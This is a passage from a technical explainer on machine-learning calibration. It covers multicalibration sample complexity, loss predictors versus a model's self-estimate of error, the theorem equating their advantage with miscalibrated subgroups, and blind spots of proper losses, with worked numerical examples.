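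This result depends on the number of groups. The lower bound requires that number to grow with 1/ε, though growth as a power of log(1/ε) is enough. The matching upper bound covers any number of groups up to a fixed power of 1/ε. If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, the ε⁻³ rate does not apply. The groups then divide the inputs into at most 2^|G| cells, and predicting the average outcome in each cell takes about 2^|G|/ε² examples, which is practical for three groups but not for 40.

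*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (August 2026) extends the analysis to predictions made up of several numbers. When the model predicts d averages at once, the exponent rises from 3 to d + 2, which is a statistical reason to calibrate a single confidence value instead of a long list of probabilities.

Patching does not achieve the best rate, ε⁻³. Converted to the same measure of error, the original algorithm's guarantee requires about ε⁻⁷ examples, and according to Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, standard methods of this type need ε⁻⁴ or more. These methods round the predictions again at every iteration and correct each level separately, so each level needs enough data of its own. The ε⁻³ rate comes from an online algorithm, which processes the examples one at a time and chooses a prediction rule before seeing each outcome. The final predictor picks one of these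 rules at random for each input, so two people who ask the same question could see different confidence values.

### Does the predictor have to be random?

Choosing the random values once and keeping them does not always preserve calibration. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two inputs. In terms of confidence, suppose a model receives two questions equally often, and always gets the first wrong and the second right. On the first question, its confidence is 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. On the second, its confidence is 2/3 two thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. The model is perfectly calibrated, because a third of the answers with confidence 1/3 are right, and so are two thirds of those with confidence 2/3. But if each question keeps one of the two values permanently, the calibration error is at least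 1/6.

Fixing the predictor's random choices does little harm on very rare inputs, because the errors average out. For very common inputs, one can estimate directly from the data how often the outcome is 1. But with only about ε⁻³ examples, there is a wide range in between, where inputs are too common to fix at random and too rare to estimate accurately. Noarov and Roth solve this by computing a confidence interval for each input's true probability, which narrows as the input appears more often, and allowing only predictions in or near that interval. The more common an input is, the less its allowed predictions can vary, so fixing the random choices adds little error.

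A method published in June 2026 produces a deterministic predictor from about (1/ε + log|G|)/ε² examples, so the best rate doesn't require randomness. Its training time is still polynomial in the number of groups |G|, not in log|G|, so searching very large collections of groups remains difficult.

Randomness does help with calibrated multiaccuracy, the weaker condition that combines overall calibration with correct averages in each group. In November, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) determined its rates in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*. The last column of the table gives the formulas' values for ε = 0.01 and 10,000 groups. These values omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful only for comparison.

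| Requirement | Predictor | Examples needed | Size of formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Random or deterministic | ε⁻² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Random | log\|G\|/ε² + ε^(−5/2) | 190,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Deterministic | log\|G\|/ε² + (log\|G\|)^(1/3) ε^(−8/3) | 540,000 |
| Multicalibration | Random or deterministic | log\|G\|/ε² + ε⁻³ | 1,090,000 |

The multicalibration rate holds when the number of groups is at least a sufficiently large power of log(1/ε). The deterministic rate for calibrated multiaccuracy requires more groups, at least some power of 1/ε. Calibrated multiaccuracy loses its advantage over multicalibration when log|G| reaches about 1/ε, where the rates in all three lower rows grow as ε⁻³.

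A random predictor needs less data here because it can round randomly. Suppose the permitted confidence values include 0.7 and 0.8, and the model's unrounded score is 0.73. Reporting 0.7 every time introduces an error of 0.03. Reporting 0.7 with probability 0.7 and 0.8 with probability 0.3 keeps the average at 0.73, so the group averages do not change. Lu and colleagues also space the permitted values so that the calibration errors from neighbouring intervals nearly cancel. With m values, the rounding error falls to about 1/m², compared with 1/m for ordinary rounding. The same accuracy therefore requires fewer values, which reduces the data needed. Their deterministic method recovers part of this saving by grouping inputs into categories and giving each category its average score, but carrying it out directly can take exponential time.

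## What estimate of its own errors does a model already give?

A loss predictor estimates a model's errors separately, without changing the model's confidence as patching does. To tell whether it adds any information, we have to compare its estimate with the error rate that the model's confidence already implies.

### The loss predictor and the self-estimate

A loss predictor is a function f that takes information about an input and estimates the loss a fixed base model will incur on it. For the 0-1 loss, this estimate is a probability of error. A developer trains f by ordinary regression, running the base model on labelled inputs, recording the losses, and fitting f to them by minimising squared error. Each recorded loss is 0 or 1, but the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the true error rate, 1 − q(x).

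The base model's probabilities already imply an estimate of its error. Suppose a spam filter gives an email a spam probability of p(x) = 0.2 and answers "not spam". If 20% of such emails were spam, the answer would be wrong 20% of the time. Gollakota and colleagues define the self-estimate as the expected loss in a simulated world where the inputs are real but each label is 1 with probability p(x). For the 0-1 loss, this is 1 − s(x), or the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x) when there are two classes. They call it the self-entropy predictor because the same calculation for other losses gives various forms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

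This is a fair baseline because anyone who has the model's output can compute it, without labels or training. With a weaker baseline, a loss predictor could appear to add information just by copying the model's confidence. Suppose a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.6 on half of its answers and 0.9 on the rest, so its overall error rate is 25%. A loss predictor that returned 1 − s(x) would beat a constant estimate of 0.25 by 0.0225 in squared error.

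### Measuring the advantage

The advantage of a loss predictor is the squared error of the self-estimate minus its own squared error. With ℓ = 1 − r for the 0-1 loss,

adv(f) = E[(ℓ − (1 − s(x)))²] − E[(ℓ − f)²].

Since ℓ − (1 − s) = s − r, the first term is the Brier score of the model's confidence. The second is the Brier score with 1 − f as the confidence instead. The advantage is therefore how much the Brier score improves when 1 − f replaces the model's confidence. It depends only on s, r and f, so it applies to any number of classes.

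In the first example of groups A and B, where confidence was 0.8 on every question, the self-estimate is always 0.2. A loss predictor that returns the true error rates, 0.1 on A and 0.3 on B, lowers the squared error from 0.16 to 0.15. Its advantage is therefore 0.01, the largest possible here because the remaining 0.15 comes from chance. A predictor that returned 0.3 on A and 0.1 on B would have an advantage of −0.03.

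We can work out the largest possible advantage for any kind of information. Let φ stand for everything the loss predictor receives, including p(x), and let m(φ) be the base model's accuracy on inputs with that information. The best loss predictor returns 1 − m(φ), and its advantage is

E[(s(x) − m(φ))²].

More information can raise this maximum but never lower it. A predictor trained on limited data may still perform well below it, and irrelevant information can make training harder.

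### What information can a loss predictor use?

Gollakota and colleagues distinguish loss predictors by the information they receive. Each row of the table adds something to p(x).

| Level | Information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | p(x) | A correction curve fitted to the model's probabilities |
| Input-aware | p(x) and the input | A regression on a bank customer's records and the model's prediction |
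| Internal representation | p(x), the input, and values the base model computes on the way to its answer | An extra output attached to a network's hidden layers |
| External representation | p(x), the input, and information from another source | A doctor's notes, or features computed by a different model |

The self-estimate is a prediction-only loss predictor. The input-aware loss predictors were decision trees, boosted trees, support vector regression models and small neural networks, fitted to the losses of classifiers trained on tabular data about credit default and bank marketing.

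The base model computes its internal representation from the input, so the representation contains no new facts about the input, and a loss predictor as powerful as the base model could compute it too. The representation helps when the loss predictor is much smaller than the base model, as it usually is. For example, Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, trained a network with two hidden layers on the 512 numbers that an 18-layer image classifier computes just before its answer. A network of that size would have little chance of finding equally useful features in the raw pixels.

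External information can include facts that are not in the input. Gollakota and colleagues describe a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere, but also has its doctors' observations and the patients' medical histories. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.8 on every scan, and its accuracy is 0.9 for patients without a certain symptom and 0.7 for equally many patients with it. If the scans don't reveal the symptom, 0.8 is the right confidence given the scan, and no input-aware loss predictor has an advantage. The hospital's loss predictor can still gain 0.01 by using the doctors' observations.

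Features from a different model are a less clear case. Gollakota and colleagues cite work that used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to diagnose the failures of an image classifier. CLIP computes its features from the same image, so they add no facts about that image. But they reflect what CLIP learned from a much larger training set, which a small loss predictor could not have learned from a few thousand recorded errors.

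### Loss predictors built into networks

Engineers were training loss predictors on internal representations before the theory existed. *Learning Loss for Active Learning* (Yoo and Kweon, 2019) used one to choose which unlabelled images to pay people to label. Yoo and Kweon attached a small module to several hidden layers of a network and trained it together with the network to predict the network's loss on each image. People then labelled the images with the highest predicted losses.

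Squared error did not work well for training this module, because the network's losses shrink as it learns and the module mostly followed that change in scale. Yoo and Kweon instead trained it on pairs of images, with a penalty unless the image with the larger loss scored higher by at least a fixed margin. The resulting scores rank images by predicted loss but have no fixed scale, so a score of 2 does not correspond to any particular loss, and we cannot compute an advantage from it.

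On CIFAR-10, a ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, the module eventually ranked 90.7% of pairs correctly. The classifier's own probabilities can also rank images by expected loss, so this figure alone does not show that the module had learned anything beyond them. A more informative test is to use each to choose images for labelling. After the last round, the classifier's accuracy was 91.0% when images were chosen by the module's scores, 90.6% when they were chosen by the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, and 87.6% when they were chosen at random. Entropy therefore gave most of the benefit without a loss predictor. The module helped more in locating people's joints in photographs, where the network produces heatmaps instead of class probabilities. Its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the actual loss, compared with 0.45 for an entropy computed from the heatmaps.

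*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known loss predictor of this kind, which is part of a model that outlines objects in images. A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so the model produces three outlines, or masks, and ranks them by estimating each mask's intersection over union (IoU), the area that the mask and the true object share divided by the area that they cover together. According to the paper's *Supplementary material* (2023), a small additional output makes this estimate, and the team trained it with squared error against the true IoU. They also used the estimates to filter the dataset released with the model, which contains 1.1 billion masks, by keeping only masks with a predicted IoU of at least 88%.

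As Gollakota and colleagues point out, a segmentation model does not necessarily estimate its own errors, so here the extra output can supply an estimate that would otherwise be missing. *SAMRefiner* (2025) found that picking masks by predicted IoU gave worse results than picking them by true IoU, and retrained the IoU output with a ranking penalty much like Yoo and Kweon's. The later model *SAM 3* (2025) still trains an IoU output for tracking objects in video, but when pre-training its image detector it drops the IoU loss and uses the classification output in place of a separate IoU prediction.

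### From confidence back to the predicted probability

Most results on multicalibration concern p(x), while the self-estimate depends on s(x). For a binary classifier, the errors in p(x) and s(x) are closely linked.

- If the answer is 1, then s = p and r = y, so s − r = p − y.
- If the answer is 0, then s = 1 − p and r = 1 − y, so s − r = y − p.

The error in the confidence is therefore the error in the predicted probability, with its sign reversed when the model answers 0. This reversal can hide errors, as in an invented example of two spam filters that each answer "spam" for half of their emails.

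| Emails | Average p | Share that is spam | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1, answer "spam" | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Filter 1, answer "not spam" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Filter 1, all | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Filter 2, answer "spam" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Filter 2, answer "not spam" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Filter 2, all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Filter 1 has perfectly calibrated confidence, but its predicted probabilities are always 0.1 too low. Filter 2 predicts the overall share of spam correctly, but its confidence is always 0.1 too high. All of these errors are visible in both s and p once we separate the emails by the filter's answer.

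The same holds within any group. Calibrating the confidence in a group, separately for each answer, is the same as calibrating p in that group. In terms of weight functions, let σ be 1 when the answer is 1 and −1 when it is 0. Then

E[(r − s)c] = E[(y − p)σc].

Since σ depends only on p(x), a weight function that may depend on the prediction can include σ as a factor. If the class of weight functions contains σc whenever it contains c, the confidence and the predicted probability have the same multicalibration error.

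This also matters for prediction-only loss predictors, because they receive p(x) and not just s(x). On Filter 1, such a predictor can return 0.1 for emails marked "spam" and 0.3 for the others. That gives it an advantage of 0.01 over a self-estimate of 0.2, even though the filter's confidence is calibrated.

### Two definitions of the baseline

Two definitions of the self-estimate are easy to confuse. Gollakota and colleagues compute it from the probabilities the model outputs. In a thesis appendix, Rabanser defines it as E[ℓ | h(x)], where h(x) is the model's prediction. Read literally, this is the actual error rate among inputs that receive that prediction. The thesis also equates it with the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is correct only if the model is calibrated. The article *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) contains the same definition.

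The difference is large for a model that is simply overconfident. Suppose its confidence is 0.9 on every answer and it gets 70% of them right. The stated error rate is 0.1, and a loss predictor that always returns 0.3 has an advantage of 0.2² = 0.04. The actual error rate is 0.3, so the same loss predictor has no advantage over it. No prediction-only loss predictor can beat the actual error rate, because that rate is the best estimate possible from the prediction alone.

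In general, the largest possible advantage over the stated error rate is the sum of two parts:

E[(s(x) − m(p))²] + E[(m(p) − m(φ))²],

where m(p) is the accuracy among inputs with the same predicted probability. The first part is what recalibration could achieve, and the second is what the additional information contributes. Only the second part remains if the baseline is the actual error rate. The following table assumes two groups of equal size, and a loss predictor that can distinguish them.

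| Confidence | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Largest advantage over stated error rate | Largest advantage over actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The theorem linking a loss predictor's advantage to miscalibration also depends on this choice. Gollakota and colleagues prove it with the stated error rate as the baseline. It would fail with the actual error rate, because a model could then be badly overconfident without giving any loss predictor an advantage, as in the first row.

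The actual error rate is a natural choice in one setting, when a classifier outputs only a label and no probability. For these classifiers, Gollakota and colleagues use the actual frequency of y = 1 among inputs that receive the same answer. They require that no systematic relabelling would reduce the loss. For instance, an image classifier would not improve if it answered "dog" every time it now answers "cat". The resulting baseline is coarse because it assigns the same error rate to every input with the same answer, and computing it requires labelled data.

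Rabanser's experiments compute the self-estimate as 1 minus the model's largest stated probability, which agrees with Gollakota and colleagues but not with the appendix's formula. The loss predictor's advantage over this self-estimate can come partly or entirely from the model's ordinary overconfidence. To find out how much the additional information contributes, an experimenter can first recalibrate the base model on the loss predictor's training data, then measure the advantage that remains.

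## Why does beating the self-estimate amount to finding a miscalibrated subgroup?

A loss predictor can beat the self-estimate only by changing it on some inputs, and the changes help only if they tend to follow the errors in the model's confidence. For the 0-1 loss, the self-estimate is 1 − s and the actual loss is 1 − r, so the self-estimate misses the loss by

(1 − r) − (1 − s) = s − r.

This is also the amount by which the model's confidence exceeds its correctness. The model is overconfident on inputs where raising the error estimate makes it more accurate, and underconfident where lowering the estimate does. Gollakota and colleagues formalized this observation in a theorem that bounds the advantage of loss predictors and the multicalibration error in terms of each other.

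### The theorem

Let F be a class of loss predictors that each return a number between 0 and 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. The theorem uses two other classes derived from F.

The class C consists of weight functions. For each f in F, it contains the difference between f and the self-estimate:

C = { f − (1 − s) : f in F }.

The class F′ consists of loss predictors. It contains everything we can get by starting at the self-estimate and moving a fraction of the way towards some f in F, or the same distance in the opposite direction:

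F′ = { (1 − β)(1 − s) + βf : f in F, −1 ≤ β ≤ 1 },

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. Setting β = 1 gives f itself, so F′ contains all of F. Setting β = 0 gives the self-estimate, so the best advantage in F′ is never negative.

Write MCE(C) for the multicalibration error over C, the largest value of |E[(r − s)c]| for any c in C. For the 0-1 loss, Theorem 4.1 of Gollakota and colleagues then states that

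½ · (best advantage in F) ≤ MCE(C) ≤ √(best advantage in F′).

They write the theorem in terms of p(x) and for a general loss, which adds a factor to the weight functions. For the 0-1 loss this factor is always 1 or −1, and it disappears when we write the errors as s − r.

One inequality implies that if a model's multicalibration error over C is at most 0.001, no loss predictor in F has an advantage above 0.002. The other implies that if no loss predictor in F′ has an advantage above 0.0001, the model's multicalibration error over C is at most 0.01.

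### From an advantage to a miscalibrated group

To prove the left-hand inequality, take any loss predictor f and write δ = f − (1 − s) for the change it makes to the self-estimate. The self-estimate's error is s − r, and f's error is s − r − δ. The advantage is therefore

adv(f) = E[(s − r)²] − E[(s − r − δ)²] = 2E[δ(s − r)] − E[δ²].

The first term is positive if the changes tend to have the same sign as the errors in confidence. The second term is a penalty that grows with the size of the changes, whether they are right or wrong.

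Suppose f has an advantage of α > 0. Rearranging gives

E[δ(s − r)] = (α + E[δ²])/2,

which is greater than α/2. So δ, which belongs to C, is a witness to a multicalibration error of more than α/2. To find the witness, we only have to subtract the self-estimate from the loss predictor's output.

For example, the model's confidence is 0.8 on each of the 1,000 questions in groups A and B, so its self-estimate is always 0.2. The group-aware loss predictor returns 0.1 on A and 0.3 on B.

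| Answers | Number | s − r | δ | δ(s − r) | Squared error of self-estimate | Squared error of loss predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 450 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| A, wrong | 50 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.08 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| B, right | 350 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| B, wrong | 150 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The loss predictor does worse than the self-estimate on 400 of the questions, the wrong answers in A and the right ones in B. It does better on the other 600, and its average advantage over all 1,000 questions is 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01. The formula gives the same result, 2 × 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.01, because E[δ(s − r)] is 0.01 and δ² is 0.01 everywhere.

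If F contains only this loss predictor, MCE(C) is 0.01 and the theorem becomes 0.005 ≤ 0.01 ≤ 0.1. The error is only 0.01, although the model's confidence is off by 0.1 on every question, because f never differs from the self-estimate by more than 0.1, which keeps the weights in C small. A weight function equal to −1 on A and 1 on B would give an error of 0.1. Multicalibration errors over C are therefore not comparable with errors over a class of ordinary subgroups.

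The witness δ can take many values, but we can always extract an ordinary subgroup from it. For a threshold t between 0 and 1, let O be the inputs where f exceeds the self-estimate by more than t, and U the inputs where it falls short by more than t. An input with δ = 0.3 belongs to O for 30% of the possible thresholds, and one with δ = −0.3 belongs to U for 30% of them. Define the weighted error on each set as the average of s − r there, multiplied by the set's share of the population. The weighted error on O minus that on U, averaged over all thresholds, equals E[δ(s − r)]. This average is more than α/2, so the difference must exceed α/2 for at least one threshold. At that threshold, the model is either overconfident on O or underconfident on U, with a weighted error larger than α/4 in size.

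In the example, any threshold below 0.1 makes O equal to B and U equal to A. Each has a gap of 0.1 and contains half of the inputs, so its weighted error is 0.05, which is 20 times the guaranteed 0.0025.

### From a miscalibrated group to an advantage

For the other direction, suppose we have a weight function δ with values between −1 and 1 and E[δ(s − r)] = β > 0. We can build a loss predictor by adding a small multiple of δ to the self-estimate:

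f = (1 − s) + βδ.

The same formula as before gives f an advantage of 2β² − β²E[δ²], which is at least β² because δ² never exceeds 1. Patching achieves the same reduction in squared error when it adds a multiple of a witness to the model's confidence. As with patching, clipping f to the range from 0 to 1 cannot increase the squared error. If E[δ(s − r)] is negative, we subtract the multiple, which is why F′ allows negative values of β. Applying this bound to the weight function in C with the largest error proves the right-hand inequality.

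Gollakota and colleagues say that the two inequalities behind their proof are well known from boosting and gradient descent. Their contribution was to connect these inequalities to loss prediction by showing that the self-estimate's error is another form of the model's calibration error.

The right-hand side needs the larger class F′ because a loss predictor can find the right groups but change the estimate too much. Suppose F contains a single loss predictor f, which returns 0 on A and 0.6 on B. It correctly identifies the group where the model is underconfident and the group where it is overconfident, but it overshoots in both. Its changes are −0.2 on A and 0.4 on B, so E[δ(s − r)] is 0.03 and E[δ²] is 0.10. Its advantage is 2(0.03) − 0.10 = −0.04, which is worse than the self-estimate. But δ is still a witness, and moving 30% of the way from the self-estimate to f gives estimates of 0.14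 on A and 0.32 on B, which have an advantage of 0.009.

A loss predictor can be informative even if it ranks the groups in the wrong order. The predictor that returns 0.3 on A and 0.1 on B has an advantage of −0.03, but F′ with β = −1 turns it into the correct one. A poor result from a trained loss predictor is therefore weak evidence that the model is multicalibrated, unless the experimenter has also tried blending the predictor with the self-estimate.

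### Why the two bounds are so far apart

The bounds are far apart. If MCE(C) is 0.01, the theorem allows a best advantage of up to 0.02 in F but guarantees only 0.0001 in F′. Most of this gap arises because the proof takes a step of length β along δ, which is safe for every weight function but usually far too short.

For a step of length t, the advantage is 2tE[δ(s − r)] − t²E[δ²]. This is largest at t = E[δ(s − r)]/E[δ²], where it equals

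(E[δ(s − r)])² / E[δ²].

The numerator is the β² from the proof. The denominator is at most 1, and it is very small if δ is zero on most inputs, as it is when the weight function selects a small group.

Take a group that makes up 1% of all inputs, on which the model has a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.5. Let δ be 1 on this group and 0 elsewhere. Then E[δ(s − r)] is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, and E[δ²] is 0.01. The following table gives the advantage for different step lengths.

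| Step length | Estimated error rate in the group | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.004 (the proof's choice) | 0.104 | 0.000032 |
| 0.4 (the best choice) | 0.5 | 0.0016 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

The proof guarantees an advantage of only 0.004² = 0.000016. The step it uses achieves about twice that, but still hardly changes the estimate. The best step replaces the estimate with the group's actual error rate and achieves 100 times the guaranteed advantage. For a group with share μ and gap Δ, the guarantee is μ²Δ² and the best step achieves μΔ², so the ratio is always 1/μ.

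Even the best correction gives a loss predictor only a small advantage over the self-estimate when the miscalibrated subgroup is small. Fully correcting a 40-point error on 1% of inputs reduces the overall squared error by 0.0016, about as much as correcting a 4-point error on every input.

Choosing a better step cannot improve the theorem's constants, because each bound is nearly exact in some cases. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) had already proved the same pair of bounds for ordinary calibration in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*. They compared smooth calibration error with the largest reduction in squared error from smoothly adjusting the predictions, where "smoothly" means that the adjustments for two inputs differ by no more than their predictions do. Two of their examples show the extreme cases.

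- A model predicts 0.51 for a fair coin. Its calibration error is 0.01. The best adjustment lowers the prediction to 0.5, and the squared error falls by 0.01² = 0.0001.
- A model predicts 0.49 for an outcome that never happens and 0.51 for an equally common one that always does. The smoothness condition allows only a small adjustment, to 0.48 and 0.52. The calibration error is 0.0049, but the squared error falls by 0.0097, almost twice as much.

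In the coin example, the error is small and the adjustment removes all of it, so the offsetting term cancels half of the benefit. In the other example, the errors are much larger than the allowed adjustments, so the offsetting term is negligible. Błasiok and colleagues also extended their bounds to multicalibration, using weight functions that depend on both the input and the prediction.

The gap between the bounds disappears if we measure multicalibration by squared errors. Fedorova and colleagues use such a definition. For each group, they square the difference between confidence and accuracy at every confidence level, average the squares over the members of the group, and require the result to be at most α divided by the group's share of all inputs. Multiplying both sides by that share gives

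Σ over v of P(x in S and s(x) = v) · (v − accuracy on those inputs)² ≤ α.

The left side equals the largest advantage a loss predictor can have if it changes the self-estimate only on S and chooses the change based on the confidence level. A model therefore satisfies their definition if and only if no such loss predictor has an advantage above α for any group S in the collection. The 1% group has a value of 0.0016, so it passes at α = 0.002 and fails at α = 0.001.

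### What "equivalent" means here

The equivalence is relative to a class of loss predictors and the information they receive. In the example of groups A and B, suppose F contains only loss predictors that receive the model's confidence and nothing else. Each returns a constant, and no constant beats 0.2, so the best advantage is zero. The weight functions in C are also constant, and they all have zero error. The theorem therefore holds with zero on both sides, even though the confidence is wrong by 0.1 on every question. Loss predictors that receive only the model's prediction correspond to calibration, those that also receive the input correspond to multicalibration, and those that receive internal activations or outside data correspond to representation-aware multicalibration.

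The theorem also uses different classes, F and F′, on its two sides. If F contains every blend of its members with the self-estimate, as a sufficiently flexible class may, F′ adds nothing to it. In that case, no loss predictor in F has a positive advantage if and only if the multicalibration error over C is zero. Without this property, a class can contain witnesses but no useful loss predictor, as did the class whose only member returned 0 on A and 0.6 on B.

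Gollakota and colleagues conclude from the equivalence that a developer can look for multicalibration errors by training a loss predictor with any good regression software and checking whether it beats the self-estimate. The developer doesn't need to list the groups in advance. The comparison should use fresh data, because a flexible regression can always find patterns in the noise of its own training set.

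A positive advantage proves that the model is miscalibrated, but testing whether the correlation E[δ(s − r)] is positive is more sensitive. Suppose a loss predictor correctly returns 0.5 on the 1% group, and we have 10,000 fresh labelled inputs, about 100 of them in the group. The estimate of E[δ(s − r)] will typically be eight standard errors above zero, but the estimated advantage will be only four. Subtracting E[δ²] halves the quantity we are trying to detect without reducing the noise, so testing for an advantage takes about four times as much data to be equally certain. A developer who only wants to know whether the model is miscalibrated should test the correlation, and one who wants to use the loss predictor should measure its advantage.

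A fast method for finding either a loss predictor or a witness would also give a fast method for finding the other, because converting a loss predictor into a witness takes one subtraction, and the reverse takes one multiplication and one addition. The guarantees weaken with each conversion. An advantage of 0.01 guarantees a witness of 0.005, which guarantees an advantage of only 0.000025. But a loss predictor rebuilt from δ with the best step length is always at least as good as the original, because a step of length 1 returns the original.

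Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved a hardness result for multicalibration, which suggests that loss prediction faces the same obstacle. For a rich class, a useful loss predictor may exist even though no training method can find it in a reasonable time.

The difficulty of auditing a model also depends on whether the auditor wants to find a violation or measure the total error. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) considers auditors who can search a class of groups only through empirical risk minimisation, a standard routine that returns the function in the class that best fits a weighted sample. At a single confidence level, one or two calls to this routine find the group with the largest error. But the usual total error adds up one group's errors across all levels, and the model may be overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others,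 so the auditor has to search for the group and the sign of its error at each level together.

Okoroafor proves that even approximating this total within a small constant factor can be NP-hard, including for some classes where the routine itself is very fast. Under standard assumptions, this means no fast method works in every case. For a model with m confidence levels, the paper's accurate method makes 2^m calls, or about 1,000 for 10 levels and 10³⁰ for 100. A rougher estimate, within a factor of √m and a small additive error, needs fewer than 4m calls. For some classes, training a new multicalibrated model is easier than measuring the error of an existing one.

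The difficulty disappears under a stricter requirement, swap multicalibration, which lets the auditor choose a different group at each level. Each level can then be audited separately, so 2m calls are enough, or 200 for 100 levels. In loss prediction, the corresponding approach is to train a separate regression at each confidence level. This makes the search easier but leaves less data for each regression. Okoroafor's bounds show the same trade-off, because the number of examples needed to estimate the swap error grows with the product of the number of levels and the complexity of the class, while for the usual error it grows only with their sum.

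## Does the result depend on which loss is predicted?

The equivalence between loss prediction and multicalibration holds for many losses besides the 0-1 loss. But the choice of loss determines how much each calibration error affects the estimated loss, so a badly wrong probability can give an exact estimate of one loss and a poor estimate of another.

### Proper losses

A loss ℓ(y, p) is the penalty for predicting the probability p when the label is y. It is proper if, whenever the label is 1 with probability q, predicting p = q minimizes the expected loss. Squared loss, (y − p)², is proper, and so is log loss, which is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. The 0-1 loss is also proper, because rounding the true probability gives the more likely label. It is not strictly proper, because other predictions on the same side of 1/2 have the same expected loss.

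*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) points out that any decision based on a probability defines a proper loss. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, the penalty is 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for being caught in the rain without one. The best policy is to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. The loss of a forecast is the penalty that results from following this policy with that forecast.

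For any of these losses, the self-estimate is the expected loss if the label really were 1 with probability p:

H(p) = p·ℓ(1, p) + (1 − p)·ℓ(0, p).

The actual loss differs from it by a multiple of the error in the prediction:

ℓ(y, p) = H(p) + (y − p)H′(p), where H′(p) = ℓ(1, p) − ℓ(0, p).

Setting y to 0 and then to 1 confirms this. For a proper loss, H′(p) is also the slope of H, which explains the notation. Where H has a corner, as it does at p = 1/2 for the 0-1 loss, the value of H′(p) depends on how the model breaks ties.

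| Loss | Self-estimate H(p) | H′(p) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | p(1 − p) | 1 − 2p |
| Log loss | −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) | log((1 − p)/p) |
| 0-1 loss | the smaller of p and 1 − p | 1 if the answer is 0, −1 if it is 1 |
| Umbrella | the smaller of 0.9p and 0.1(1 − p) | 0.9 below p = 0.1, −0.1 from there up |

The theorem of Gollakota and colleagues still applies if the calibration residual y − p is multiplied by H′(p). The weight functions in C become (f − H(p))H′(p), and the two bounds stay the same for any proper loss with values between 0 and 1. Log loss has no upper limit, so it needs extra conditions on the predicted probabilities. For the 0-1 loss, H′(p) is the sign that turns y − p into s − r.

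The factor also determines how much a loss predictor can gain. If q(φ) is the share of positive labels among inputs with information φ, the largest possible advantage is

E[H′(p)² (q(φ) − p)²].

The next table shows this for a model whose prediction is the same on every input and 0.1 away from the true frequency.

| Prediction | Squared loss | 0-1 loss | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0081 | 0.01 | 0.0081 |
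| 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.8 | 0.0036 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.95 | 0.0081 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

For the umbrella decision, an error of 0.1 matters most when the forecast is low. If the forecast is 0.05 but the true chance of rain is 0.15, the expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home is 0.135 instead of the estimated 0.045. If the forecast is 0.6 but the true chance is 0.7, the person takes the umbrella either way, and the expected loss is 0.03 instead of the estimated 0.04.

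### Blind spots

A model that predicts p = 1/2 on every input is badly miscalibrated if 70% of the labels are positive. Its squared loss is (1/2)² = 0.25 whether the label is 0 or 1. The self-estimate, p(1 − p), is also 0.25, so no loss predictor can improve on it despite the miscalibration.

If the model answers "positive" when the probabilities are tied, its error rate is 0.3, while its self-estimate of the 0-1 loss is 0.5. A loss predictor that always returns 0.3 therefore has an advantage of 0.2² = 0.04.

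Gollakota and colleagues call a prediction p a blind spot for a loss if H′(p) = 0, which means the loss is the same for both labels. Squared loss and log loss each have one, at 1/2. The 0-1 loss has none, because its H′ jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through zero. They predicted squared loss in their experiments, so calibration errors near 1/2 contribute very little to the advantages they report.

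They suggest avoiding the problem by auditing with several strictly proper losses that have different blind spots. One way to construct such losses is to add a constant when the label is positive. For example, (y − p)² + 0.4y is still strictly proper, because the added term doesn't depend on the prediction, but its blind spot is at 0.7. For the model that always predicts 1/2, the self-estimate of this loss is 0.45 and the true average is 0.53, so a loss predictor can now gain 0.08² = 0.0064.

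Near a blind spot, H′(p) shrinks the noise in the observed losses by the same factor as the gap. The gap at a single predicted value is therefore no harder to detect unless H′(p) is zero. But a regression over all inputs minimises the total squared error, and inputs near the blind spot contribute little to it. A flexible regression may therefore fail to learn a pattern there that it would have learned from the 0-1 loss.

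### Classifiers that output only labels

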